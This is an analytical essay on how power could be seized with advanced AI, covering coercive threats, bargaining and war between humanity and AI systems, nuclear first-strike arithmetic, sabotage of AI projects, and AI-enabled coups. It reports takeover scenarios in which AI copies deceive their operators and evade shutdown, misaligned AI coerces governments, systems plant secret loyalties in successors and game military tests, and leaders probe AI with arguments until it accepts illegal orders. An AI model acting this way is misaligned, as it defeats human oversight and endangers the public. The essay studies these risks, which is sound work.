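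According to the notes, a credible threat also does not have to hurt the opponent more than the person making it, contrary to common belief. Schelling gives the example of a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, who walks around London with explosives in his jacket and his hand on the detonator. The police leave him alone because they believe he would blow himself up along with them.

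The most extreme commitment device is the doomsday machine, which the strategist Herman Kahn imagined in 1960. It is a computer that destroys all human life if it detects certain acts, such as a given number of nuclear explosions on American soil, and nobody can call it off. Kahn thought nobody should build it, because it could kill everyone and nobody could control it.

The inequality doesn't rule out taking over the world with such a machine. If L is 100, p is 1 and s is 0.1, the limit is 90, which is more than the 60 that the target would lose under permanent control in the example. The practical obstacles are larger. A machine can recognise explosions, but "obey me" is much harder to specify as a condition that a computer can check. Other countries would try to destroy the machine before its owner finished it, and if two actors built machines with incompatible demands, nobody could satisfy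 both. If the machine had a 40 percent chance of going off accidentally whatever the target did, the limit would fall from 90 to 60, and the demand for control would no longer succeed.

AI might make automatic threats easier to arrange, because an actor could give control of a weapon to an AI system that would carry out the threat without reconsidering. Other people would still need a way to check what the system would do.

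Assurance matters as much as credibility in the inequality. In the first row of the table, either raising p by 0.1 or lowering s by 0.1 would increase the limit from 12 to 15. If s is as high as p, the limit is zero however terrible the weapon is. As Schelling writes, the prospect of certain death may stun a victim, but "it gives him no choice."

A reputation for fanaticism can therefore weaken a threat as well as strengthen it, because people who believe a fanatic would attack if they refused may also expect him to attack if they gave in. Similarly, a government that shared Barnett and Scher's expectation of extinction would have little reason to give in to a misaligned AI's threats, unless refusing meant dying sooner.

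Demands for control also raise s in a way that demands for money don't. A country that pays a ransom keeps its army and can retaliate if the blackmailer breaks the deal, but a country that hands over its army can't enforce whatever it got in return. So an actor who wants to take over the world by threats needs the most trust when it demands that everyone give up their protection against betrayal.

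### Weapons that work only in secret

Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* shows why a secret weapon is useless for bargaining. The Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but hasn't announced it yet, so the machine doesn't deter the attack that sets it off.

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* calls capabilities "public" if they still work after being disclosed and "covert" if they don't. For example, a drone swarm that an AI company has built without the state's knowledge is covert, because the government could seize the drones before they took off if the company threatened to use them. According to the essay, usually only nation-states can hold public capabilities, while both states and other groups can hold covert ones. The essay predicts that covert capabilities would cause greater harm because they are no use as threats.

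Disclosure lowers p or L in the inequality. If an actor announces an attack on a particular weakness in a computer network, p falls almost to zero once engineers fix the weakness. Announcing a pathogen might lower L somewhat, since governments could close borders and start work on a vaccine, but the pathogen could remain a serious threat. So the distinction is partly a matter of degree and depends on how fast the target can respond. A strike meant to disarm a rival usually depends on surprise, so threatening one is a poor way to bargain, even for a state.

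An actor can sometimes prove that it has a capability without revealing how it works. For example, it could black out one city for an hour. It would no longer be able to exploit the weakness it had used, but the target wouldn't know how many others remained. Without some demonstration, a secret capability is hard to tell apart from a bluff, because anyone can claim to have a pathogen. Demonstrations also help investigators find whoever is responsible, which is worse for a small group than for a state with an army to protect it.

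Leverage is therefore a better measure of what states could gain than of what a hidden group or an escaped AI could gain. A small group planning a coup with secretly loyal AI systems has no leverage from them before the day of the coup, so its score until then is zero.

### Why bargaining sometimes ends in war

If both sides understood a threat in the same way, they could usually agree on a concession without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight anyway. War destroys things, so both sides would be better off agreeing to the same outcome without fighting. Fearon thinks many common explanations fail to address this. For example, the lack of a world government to prevent wars doesn't explain why two states can't find a deal they both prefer to war.

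The philosopher Simon Goldstein uses a standard version of this bargaining model in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. Suppose A and B dispute resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins with probability w, the war destroys a fraction d of the resources, and the winner takes the rest. A can then expect w × (1 − d) from fighting, and B (1 − w) × (1 − d).

If A has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20 percent of what is at stake, each side can expect 0.4 from fighting. A will accept any deal that gives it at least 0.4, and B will accept any deal that gives A no more than 0.6. Every division between those two points is better for both than war. The width of this range is always d, the share that war destroys, so more destructive wars leave more room for a deal.

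Fearon gives two main reasons why bargaining can fail between rational states. One is that states have private information about their own strength and resolve, and a reason to exaggerate both to get a better deal. Suppose A thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, while B thinks A's chance is 40 percent. A then wants at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, but B will give up at most 1 − (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.52, so no deal satisfies both.

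If war would destroy a fraction d of everything at stake, a disagreement rules out every deal only if the two estimates of A's chance differ by more than d / (1 − d). With d = 0.2, that is 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half of everything or more, no disagreement about the odds is large enough to rule out a deal. A state might still bluff for a better deal and end up at war.

Fearon's other reason is that one side may be unable to commit to keeping the deal. He also considers disputes over things the parties can't divide, but finds this explanation less convincing because they can usually trade other things or take turns. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems too.

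The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both of Fearon's reasons to countries racing to build superintelligence. Satellites can show how large a rival's data centres are, but not which algorithms run in them, so states may badly misjudge each other's AI. The author thinks commitment is the more serious problem, and that a country that developed superintelligence on its own would be more than 50 percent likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. After that, nobody could punish it for breaking its promises. Its rivals might accept this if they were certain it would share the benefits, but they can't be, so it may be rational for them to attack first.

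The post suggests more openness about AI capabilities, though it concedes that a country might be more frightened if it learned how far ahead its rival was. It also suggests building AI systems that refuse to help their own government disempower other nations. This would lower s for every other country, if those countries could verify that the systems would refuse.

### Bargaining between people and AI systems

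Goldstein argues that both problems would be worse between humanity and AI systems. He considers systems with goals that conflict with ours, the ability to reason strategically, and roughly human-level power. They wouldn't need a government of their own, because a conflict could be a civil war or a guerrilla campaign inside existing states.

He thinks the two sides would probably disagree about who would win. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of victory, there are no past wars between humans and AI to learn from, and people who see AI as a docile tool may assume they can't lose.

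The commitment problem comes from AI systems becoming more powerful over time. A made-up example with two periods shows how this could cause a war. Each period has resources worth 1. A war in the first period decides who controls the resources in both periods and destroys 20 percent of each period's resources. AI systems have a 20 percent chance of winning a war in the first period and a 95 percent chance in the second.

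If humanity attacks now, it can expect 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most 1, which is everything, in the first period. In the second period the AI systems could expect 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 from fighting, so they won't leave humanity more than 0.24. Keeping the peace therefore gives humanity at most 1.24, so it does better by attacking.

Both sides would prefer a deal that gave humanity 0.7 in each period to a war now. Humanity would get 1.4 instead of the 1.28 it could expect from war, and the AI systems would get 0.6 instead of 0.32. But in the second period the AI systems could get 0.76 by fighting instead of the agreed 0.3, so humanity has no reason to believe they would keep the deal. If their chance of winning rose only to 60 percent, peace could give humanity up to 1.52, and it would have no reason to attack. This is why Goldstein recommends capping increases in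 AI capabilities and worries most about sudden jumps.

Some of the most important agreements that people and AI systems could negotiate would change the balance of power between them. AI systems would be weaker in every later negotiation if they agreed to let people switch them off, and so would people if they agreed to let AI systems improve themselves.

Goldstein also expects that a war would be hard to limit once it started. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities or avoid certain weapons because each side has something similar to lose. AI systems may have no civilians or cities, and their data centres may be inside ours. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. A side that limits the war alone gets nothing, while its opponent gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side gains by holding back only if the other is more than 50 percent likely to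 do the same, and without familiar limits, neither may be that confident.

He proposes giving AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a recognisable border to respect. He also suggests giving them property rights, which would let them profit from trade and so give them more to lose in a war. These measures might make a deal easier to keep, but they would also give AI systems resources they could later use to threaten people. Whether the benefit outweighs that risk depends a lot on how much stronger the systems are likely to become.

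Goldstein excludes systems that are dramatically stronger than people because he thinks strategic models don't apply to them, just as they don't apply to people stepping on anthills. The arithmetic still works for such systems. If an AI had a 99 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1 percent of the resources, both sides would still prefer some deals to fighting, but those deals would leave humanity with only between 1 and 2 percent of everything.

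## Measuring by military superiority over every rival

An AI that could expect to win a war against everyone with little loss to itself would hardly need threats, because it could disarm anyone who refused to give in. Military superiority measures how close an actor is to that position. Unlike destructive capacity, it depends on what rivals can do in return, so a new weapon adds little to it if every rival soon has the same one.

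*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", the belief that the first actor to develop sufficiently advanced AI will gain military superiority over every rival. For this to happen, the leader would have to extend its lead by automating AI research, use that lead to develop new weapons, and disable its opponents with them with little expense or loss. Its own AI would also have to obey it throughout.

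### Decades of military research in a few years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for this belief in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to work like billions of automated scientists and engineers and to advance military technology by a century in less than ten years. A country that went through the 20th century at that speed would go from horses and rifles to tank armies in a couple of years, and to nuclear missiles a couple of years later.

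Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as evidence of how much such a lead matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally want three to five times as many troops as a dug-in defender, but the American-led coalition barely matched Iraq's numbers. It still won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He credits a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which gave the coalition guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better sensors.

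If a century of progress took ten years, a lead of two or three years in superintelligence would be worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary military progress, about the same as the coalition's lead over Iraq in the Gulf War. A lead of six months would be worth only five years. Aschenbrenner thinks that even a few months could be decisive, because the first superintelligent systems might disable older militaries by hacking before their owner had built many new weapons. This is a separate argument, and the Gulf War is not evidence for it.

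The comparison also leaves out production. By 1991 the coalition had spent years building its weapons and training people to use them, and it bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war began. If AI designs a new weapon in a month but factories need three years to make enough copies, rivals have three years to respond. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build the factories too, and that the leader's economy might grow by tens of percent a year. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) are less sure. They cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that countries are unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly, and they note that robotics has progressed slowly.

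### Superiority in numbers

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on AI that is much smarter than people. Holden Karnofsky argues on his blog, Cold Takes, that AI of roughly human ability could defeat all of humanity, by which he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumes that AI systems would work together against people and leaves aside why they would do so.

His calculation relies on the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. He adapts his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing human-level AI would need. He assumes that training the first such system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing used for training could therefore run a single copy for

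10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

It could instead run 300 million copies for one year. That is more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and about 6 percent of the world's 5 billion people of working age. Karnofsky expects the number to grow quickly, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and could research how to run more copies on the same hardware.

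The estimate depends on how much computing it takes to train the AI and to run each copy. If running a copy took a hundred times as much computing, there would be 3 million copies instead of 300 million. If instead training took only 10^27 operations, there would be 300,000. A breakthrough that needed less computing for training would therefore give its owner a smaller workforce at first, although others could repeat it more easily. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his figure for training is at the low end of the report's range. One reader of the post warns that the report could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Another asks how a developer that had spent its whole budget on training would pay for the copies. Karnofsky replies that a company that could raise the money for a speculative project could probably raise as much again once the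 project had worked.

The three hundred million copies would be remote workers rather than soldiers, so they would matter mainly for what they could invent, earn and control. Even a very large army did Iraq little good in 1991. People could also switch off the servers, but Karnofsky thinks the copies could get around this by recruiting human allies to rent property for them, or by deceiving the company that ran them, and could then build up their strength somewhere safe. They might already be operating robots and military equipment by then. This seems plausible if people have spent years handing work over to AI, but much less so in the first month, and the calculation doesn't help determine which case is more likely.

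The copies also have to stay on the same side. Karnofsky says he has no clear answer to why systems built for different purposes wouldn't have goals as varied as people's, but he thinks shared goals are reasonably likely if developers all use similar methods. If the systems do share goals, spreading AI among many companies and governments would not create a balance of power, since all of their systems might join the same side. Otherwise, the 300 million copies would split into camps, and none of them might be superior to every rival.

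### What would remove a nuclear deterrent

Unlike Iraq, Russia and China could destroy American cities in retaliation. According to a Lawfare article, discussions of war and advanced AI mostly leave this out.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that, to give one state a decisive military advantage, superintelligence would have to bring a sudden leap in military capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual gains. It would also have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. The United States might eventually win an all-out war with China, they write, but it isn't willing to lose a major city to do so. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, similarly distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue its adversaries in many ways but leaves nuclear deterrence intact, from a "strategic monopoly",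 which overturns the nuclear balance and lets the state do what it likes with its rivals.

The researcher Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the cornerstone of deterrence is a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state's second strike could stop protecting it if its leaders were unwilling to retaliate, its forces were unable to, or the attacker could absorb the damage.

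Leaders might be unwilling to retaliate with nuclear weapons if no single act against them seemed to justify a nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that autonomous weapons could do a great deal of harm without obviously crossing a nuclear red line. A leader who had already lost most of his missiles might also hold back the rest to save his remaining cities. Aschenbrenner imagines an attacker using drones to threaten every opposing leader and official with death, which might make them give in before a war began. But governments can arrange retaliation in advance, as the Soviet Union did with its "dead hand" system for launching missiles. A country about to lose its independence permanently also has less reason to hold back than one that has lost a province. An attacker that counted on restraint would be guessing how a few leaders would react in a crisis.

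To make the victim unable to retaliate, an attacker would have to destroy its warheads or cut them off from anyone who could order a launch. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to find even today's quietest submarines. At workshops on AI and nuclear security, RAND found that locating and targeting every enemy launcher would be extremely hard, although states want the ability so much that they may still pursue it. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), Fearon goes further and argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to do this.

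Whether AI gives a state military superiority depends largely on whether its rivals can develop countermeasures in time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that the United States would have been strongly tempted to strike first if it had possessed a full force of intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. In reality, progress was slow enough for both sides to protect their forces, but AI could speed up military research so much that states would not have time to do this. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the same problem, since states usually take a very long time to modify their strategic systems. A new missile submarine may have to serve for about forty years, but if AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster, forty years of ordinary progress would take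 four. The defender could also use AI, and constant innovation might preserve its ability to respond, though this would risk an arms race.

The attacker might withstand retaliation if missile defences stopped most of it. The American Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s aimed to make nuclear missiles obsolete and failed despite heavy spending, but Aschenbrenner thinks robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, says a state has a decisive advantage only if it can disarm all others at once without suffering "unacceptable damage". How much damage is unacceptable depends on the attacker. A president may find the loss of one city unacceptable, while a misaligned AI might accept the loss of several hundred if enough computers, power plants and factories survived for it to carry on.

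### Destroying 300 warheads

Suppose a rival has 300 warheads, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | 1 in 5 million |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
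| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

Larger arsenals are much harder to eliminate. If the rival had 5,000 warheads, even a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one would give the attacker less than a 1 percent chance of destroying them all. An actor that wanted superiority over every rival would also have to disarm several countries at once, because the first attack would warn the others.

Missile defence can make up for some inaccuracy. If the attacker destroys each warhead with 99 percent probability and then shoots down 90 percent of the survivors, each warhead has a one in a thousand chance of getting through. The chance that none lands is then 74 percent, as in the third row.

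It is unrealistic to assume that each warhead's survival is independent, because many warheads share a submarine. Suppose the 300 warheads are on ten submarines, each carrying 30, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each submarine. The average number of surviving warheads is still three, but the chance that none survives rises from 5 percent to 90 percent. In the other 10 percent of cases, at least 30 survive.

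All parts of an attack can also fail at once, because they might all depend on one way of tracking submarines or one flaw in a command network. If there is a 5 percent chance that the rival has secretly fixed the flaw, the attacker can't be more than 95 percent sure of success, however accurate its weapons are, and if the attack fails it may face all 300 warheads. The attacker can't rehearse on the real target, so its 99 percent is an estimate. Any warning would also give the rival time to launch before the attack was complete.

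*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a formula for when a first strike pays. Let π be the chance that the strike disarms the rival, V the value of success, D the damage if it fails, and I the cost of mounting it. If the attacker would otherwise be safe, striking pays only if

V > (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

If we ignore I for simplicity, success has to be worth about 19 times the damage from failure when π is 5 percent, but only about a third of that damage when π is 74 percent.

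*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the interview, is more optimistic about restraint. It argues that a strike that destroyed 95 percent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal would change little, because the remaining 5 percent could still do enormous damage, and that most leaders would not gamble without complete certainty. It adds that the United States didn't use its early nuclear monopoly to conquer the world. This is some evidence about how leaders behave when they feel reasonably secure.

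A frightened leader might strike at much worse odds. Suppose D is 100, V is 20 and π is 74 percent. Striking is then worth 0.74 × 20 − 0.26 × 100, or about −11, so a leader who feels safe will wait. But striking looks better to a leader who thinks waiting will let a rival disarm her country and who puts the expected loss from waiting at 15. She might be wrong about the rival's abilities, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. A state could therefore set off a nuclear war merely by appearing close to superiority.

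### Sabotage before dominance

A rival that expects to lose its deterrent can act before that happens. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that other states would sabotage any project that came close to dominance, because a superintelligence would endanger everyone if the project's owner lost control of it and would leave rivals at the owner's mercy if the owner kept control.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state would start with spying, then use covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, and attack data centres physically only if those failed. They think MAIM is already the default, because sabotaging an AI project is much easier than protecting one. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would raise the project's cost to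 hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still sabotage it. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a harmless one.

They mention as a precedent that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Barnett and Scher list cases in which states did sabotage weapons programmes, including the Allies' attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear project and cyberattacks on Iran's. Unlike the United States and China today, neither Germany nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Barnett and Scher also list American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear programme, which is a closer precedent because North Korea has had nuclear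 weapons since 2006, though far fewer than China or the United States.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three premises, with the United States in the lead:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent likely).
- If so, China takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60 percent).
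- If it does, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying these numbers gives about 25 percent. If each were ten points higher, the result would be 39 percent, and if each were ten points lower, 15 percent. His objection to the first premise is that an attempt to disable a whole nuclear arsenal would probably leave some warheads working, potentially dozens. On the second, he finds the strategic case for Chinese action strong but thinks China's leaders and institutions might find it hard to act. China might also fear escalation or expect to catch up by stealing American models. It might never find the right moment, because computing capacity and training runs can grow gradually without crossing any obvious line.

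The remaining 75 percent includes futures in which China does nothing because the American lead is too small to threaten it, and futures in which sabotage leads to war, so it isn't the chance of American dominance.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think sabotage could delay superintelligence but not prevent it permanently. Better algorithms and chips will keep reducing the computing that a given system needs, so a dangerous project may eventually not need a data centre large enough for others to find and attack. They also expect projects to improve their security. If hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, rivals would have only missiles left, and might fire them at a data centre they mistakenly thought was training a dangerous system.

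Barnett and Scher say that a standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and has enough ability to sabotage it, and good security reduces both. Katzke and Futerman say that an American project therefore faces a dilemma, because rivals can copy the work and keep up if spies can get in, and may attack if spies can't. So Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to a race should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of security.

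### How large the lead would have to be

Even without sabotage, being first might not bring dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. Dominance might require a large lead, such as reaching level 30 when everyone else is at level 15. People who favour a race seem to assume instead that some level will give its owner dominance even over a rival one level behind. Very advanced AI could easily defeat today's militaries but still not defeat a country with AI that was almost as good.

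They doubt that anyone will get so far ahead. Copying is often easier than inventing, and people generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale. Only level five would stop a determined and well-funded state. An intelligence explosion could still open a large gap, but it would also make it harder for the leader to control its own systems, and a government that has lost control of its AI doesn't have a decisive advantage over anyone. They say none of this is conclusive, and they lower their estimate of the benefits of racing only modestly.

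Their argument about control is a good reason for a government not to race, but a weaker reason to expect that nobody will take over, because a superintelligence that escaped its owner might have the decisive advantage itself. Theft narrows the gap between the leader and the thief, but it also means that two projects could lose control instead of one.

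## Measuring by how few people a seizure of power would need

The minimum coalition is the number of people whose cooperation a would-be ruler needs to seize power. Even a country with the best weapons in the world can depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If a country replaces its soldiers with robots of equal strength, its military position stays the same, but its minimum coalition shrinks because far fewer people can refuse.

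Davidson and colleagues make the fullest case for worrying about how few people a seizure of power would need. The reluctance of soldiers and officials to follow illegal or unethical orders has limited even dictators. One of their examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the US attorney general and then his deputy refused to dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. The next official in line obeyed, but the refusals caused an outcry that helped to end Nixon's presidency. An AI system that did what the president wanted would have dismissed the prosecutor without any outcry from inside the government. Strikes and civil disobedience would also lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' work. A new ruler could even use AI to replace the people who had helped him.

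### How AI could replace people who might refuse

Davidson and colleagues name three developments that would make coups easier: AI workforces that obey one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable AI.

A workforce that obeys one leader could arise without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, tension with a rival country pushes a military to replace soldiers with robots quickly. The head of state, who is already the legal commander, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so in some situations the robots carry out his illegal orders. This is hard to fix because, to prevent a coup, a robot would sometimes have to refuse an order that its commander insisted was legal, and many people would not trust a machine with that decision. Today's military AI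 follows instructions and leaves human operators to judge whether they are legal.

Secret loyalties are most likely to start inside an AI company. Suppose its chief executive has replaced his engineers with AI systems that obey him. He tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, that generation does the same to its successor, and eventually the company's systems are designing the army's robots. The army may test the robots carefully, but very capable AI systems would be working to get them through the tests. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues considered such deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. They expect this to change once AI does most of the development work and few people oversee it. Auditors might also have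 weaker AI than the company they inspect, or no access to its training data.

Exclusive access to advanced AI would let a few people do what now takes a large organisation. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI systems at the level of human experts, if each needs about as much computing as a human brain. For comparison, about 20 million people work in research and development worldwide. Building a private army today takes many workers a long time, and somebody would notice or reveal it. A company with AI researchers and robot factories might build one secretly, even if the country's own army had no robots. If the army did have robots, the company's leaders could instead try to take control of them by hacking.

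A head of state could also use AI for a slower kind of coup. In AXRP's *46*, a podcast interview about the report, Davidson distinguishes military coups from executive coups, in which a sitting leader removes the checks on his power one by one. He thinks established democracies have held up well against military coups but look less secure against executive ones, and considers Venezuela the best example. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and cheap AI labour would let a president use all of them selectively against his opponents. A government that could fund itself by taxing AI companies would also have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered, as happens in some oil states.

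### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose a plot needs n people and each of them refuses with probability r. If they decide independently, and a single refusal stops the plot, the chance of getting everyone's cooperation is

(1 − r)^n

If r is 5 percent, a plot that needs 100 people has about a 0.6 percent chance of getting all of them, while one that needs five has a 77 percent chance. The table gives the same calculation for other invented values.

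| Chance that each person refuses | 5 people needed | 20 people needed | 100 people needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 33% | 1% | Almost zero |

If people rarely refuse to join, cutting the coalition from 100 people to five less than triples a plot's chance of success. If one person in five refuses, the same cut raises the chance from almost zero to one in three. AI that replaces people would therefore matter most in countries where plotters now have the most trouble recruiting, which are probably established democracies.

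The formula underestimates the chances of plotters who can spare some people. If a plot approaches 100 people and needs any 90 of them, it recruits enough about 99 percent of the time, provided that those who refuse keep quiet. If anyone who refuses would go to the police, the chance of success falls back to 0.6 percent.

The historical record also fits the formula badly. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, there were around a dozen coup attempts a year in the 1970s, and roughly half succeeded. If each had needed 100 people who decided independently, a success rate of one half would mean that each person refused only 0.7 percent of the time. The rate is this low partly because plotters sound people out first, and plots that collapse early never count as attempts. The record is even less informative about company heads. Powell and Thyne's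 (2011) list of coups since 1950 includes only attempts by elites who belong to the state apparatus.

### Why officers join coups

The larger problem with the formula is that officers watch each other. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing power*, studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He treats coups as coordination games, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*). He rejects the idea that they are like battles, which the stronger side wins, or elections, which the more popular side wins. Most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed said their politics had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to be on the winning side and didn't want to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause.

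Suppose an officer gains 1 by joining a coup that wins, loses 4 by joining one that fails, and loses 1 by staying out of one that wins. Staying out of a failed coup neither gains nor loses him anything. If he thinks the coup will win with probability q, joining is worth q − 4(1 − q) and staying out is worth −q, so he joins if q is more than two thirds. If every officer puts the chance at 60 percent, nobody joins and the coup fails. If a radio broadcast raises their estimate to 70 percent, they all join and it succeeds. Because the officers all make the same choice, the number of officers doesn't affect the outcome.

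This is why plotters so often target the radio station. They try to convince officers that most of the army has already joined them, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to a review of the book in Australian Outlook. The bluff can also work against a coup. In the Soviet Union in 1991, the top officers backed a coup and had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were isolated. The plotters doubted that their troops would obey and called off their attack on the parliament.

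Critics think Singh goes too far in dismissing ideology and civilians. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, notes that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and contrasts them with two cases from elsewhere. The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 lost support once it was clear that he had survived their bomb, because nobody thought the soldiers would turn against him while he lived. In Tokyo in 1936, undecided officers were starting to lean towards a group of rebels until the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt. Both cases can be reconciled with Singh's theory, since devotion to Hitler or the emperor let each officer predict what the others would do.

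The 2016 coup attempt in Turkey is harder to explain. The rebels captured a television station and made their broadcast, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds a case from Singh's book, in which plotters in Ghana in 1967 controlled the messaging but failed when loyal mid-level officers arrested them. Expectations clearly matter a great deal in coups, but some people refuse to go along for their own reasons, so the number of people a plot needs also matters.

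Very small groups have toppled governments. Davidson and colleagues cite the 60 soldiers who deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and the ten who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. These coups happened without AI, so counting only active plotters misses most of what a coup needs. The rest of the army has to stay out of the way, and afterwards enough people have to keep working for the country to function. On AXRP, Davidson mentions soldiers in Ghana who took power but eventually handed it back to a more democratic government because dissatisfaction was so widespread. AI can do little to shrink a group of ten, but it could replace the soldiers who might intervene and the workers who might stop cooperating.

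### When the soldiers are machines

A robot's behavior in a coup depends on how its developers trained it and who can give it orders or hack into it, so it won't necessarily change sides when a broadcast announces that the other robots have.

If 100 robots run copies of the same model, their refusals are not independent. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the model refuses illegal orders. Then either all 100 robots refuse an illegal order or none do, and the chance that none do is 95 percent. If each robot independently had a 5 percent chance of refusing, that chance would be 0.6 percent.

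A leader could also test arguments on a copy of the military's AI systems. Davidson and colleagues worry that someone with a lot of computing power could search for legal and moral arguments until the systems accepted one. If each argument had an independent 5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 50 would work is 92 percent. A human general would probably report the leader long before hearing all 50.

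The robots would not all have to be loyal. On AXRP, Davidson says that 10 percent could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. This weakens a recommendation in his own report to buy military AI from several independent developers. If five suppliers each provide a fifth of the robots, a single dishonest supplier controls 20 percent of them. To stop a seizure of power, the other robots would have to resist, which means giving machines a part in domestic power struggles. The report tentatively suggests a rule that might limit the danger, under which autonomous weapons could fight foreign invaders and other AI systems but would never fire on citizens at home.

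Well-trained robots could also make coups harder than they are now. If officers knew that every robot would refuse to help overthrow the government, a plotter who seized the radio station would find it much harder to convince them that the coup would succeed.

### From one country to the world

Taking over a country is still far from gaining irreversible control over the world. For example, Davidson and colleagues list the 1964 coup in Gabon as successful (their report gives the year as 1963). In that coup, 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'ba, but French troops put him back in office within about two days.

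A coup in the United States would be much harder to reverse, because no foreign army could easily intervene there. This is partly why Davidson and colleagues worry most about the country that leads in AI. But their report makes a much weaker argument about world takeover than about coups. Its account of how that country's new rulers might go on to dominate the world fills only a footnote, and all its detailed scenarios end with control of one country.

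A coup can spread through an army because officers expect it to succeed, but those expectations mostly don't carry over to foreign armies. An American officer who thinks the plotters have won can accept the new government and keep his job, but a broadcast from Washington gives a Chinese officer no reason to think his own army has changed sides. To take over the world, five people who had seized the United States would still have to overcome other states with intact armies and, in some cases, nuclear weapons, through military superiority or leverage. They would also need the cooperation of foreign suppliers until they could make their own advanced AI chips, because the most advanced ones come largely from factories in Taiwan that depend on Dutch machines.

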